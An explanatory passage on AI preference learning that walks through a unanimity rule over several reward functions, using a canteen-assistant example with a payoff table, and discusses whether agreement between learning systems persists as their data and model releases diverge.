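Once learners have a set of reward functions, they could take only the actions that are good according to all of them. Suppose an assistant helps to run the canteen, and three reward functions, each paired with a suitable planner, fit the woman's lunch choices. In the first, she likes cake. In the second, cake tempts her but she would rather avoid it. In the third, she likes cake but dislikes novelty. The table shows how much four possible changes would be worth to her under each reward function, compared with leaving the canteen as it is.

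| Change | Likes cake | Tempted by cake | Likes cake, dislikes novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cake next to the till | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Move the cake out of sight | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Add a new dessert | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Open a second till | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Opening the second till is the only change that is an improvement under all three rewards, so the assistant does that and leaves the desserts alone. If one of the three rewards is right, this can't make her worse off, but it may help her less than another change would. Suppose the assistant can make only one change. If she simply likes cake, she gets 0.5 from the till when she could have had 2 from a new dessert. If she is tempted, she gets 0.5 when hiding the cake would have been worth 1.

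Adding more rewards can only shorten the list of permitted changes. A fourth account, in which she enjoys chatting in the queue, would rule out even the second till. If the assistant considers every compatible reward and assumes nothing about the planner, it can never act. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal pairs each reward with its negative, so any improvement under one is a loss under the other. The rule therefore can't permit any change until normative assumptions narrow the set of rewards.

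It also favours the status quo. If the cake is already next to the till, the assistant will leave it there, which suits a woman who likes cake but doesn't help one who is tempted by it.

### Whether agreement would last

Learners that agree at release will then interact with different people. Suppose two learners use the same rule and both give honesty and politeness weights of 0.5. The first then receives comparisons showing that people weight honesty at 0.7 and politeness at only 0.3, so it adopts those weights. It now ranks a rude, honest reply above a polite lie, while the second still ranks them equally. Sharing the new comparisons would restore agreement, but companies have commercial reasons to keep such data private, and users may not want them to share it.

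Learners that keep whole sets of rewards have more protection. New data remove rewards from each set, but the true reward remains in both if the learners' assumptions are correct and the person's wants stay the same. One learner may then act where the other does not, but any action either takes under the unanimity rule is an improvement according to the true reward. If an assumption is false, one or both sets may lose the true reward, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

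Developers also replace their models every few months. *Are We Aligned?* (2025), which compared how 23 language models and groups of people rank values such as privacy and fairness, found that releases within one family differed in how closely they matched people. A test of agreement between this year's models may therefore be a poor guide to next year's. However, Jiang and colleagues mention that developers may be training on text generated by other companies' models. This could keep models similar while all of them drift away from what people want.

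Agreement that comes from a shared normative assumption should last longest, because records of behaviour can't overturn it.
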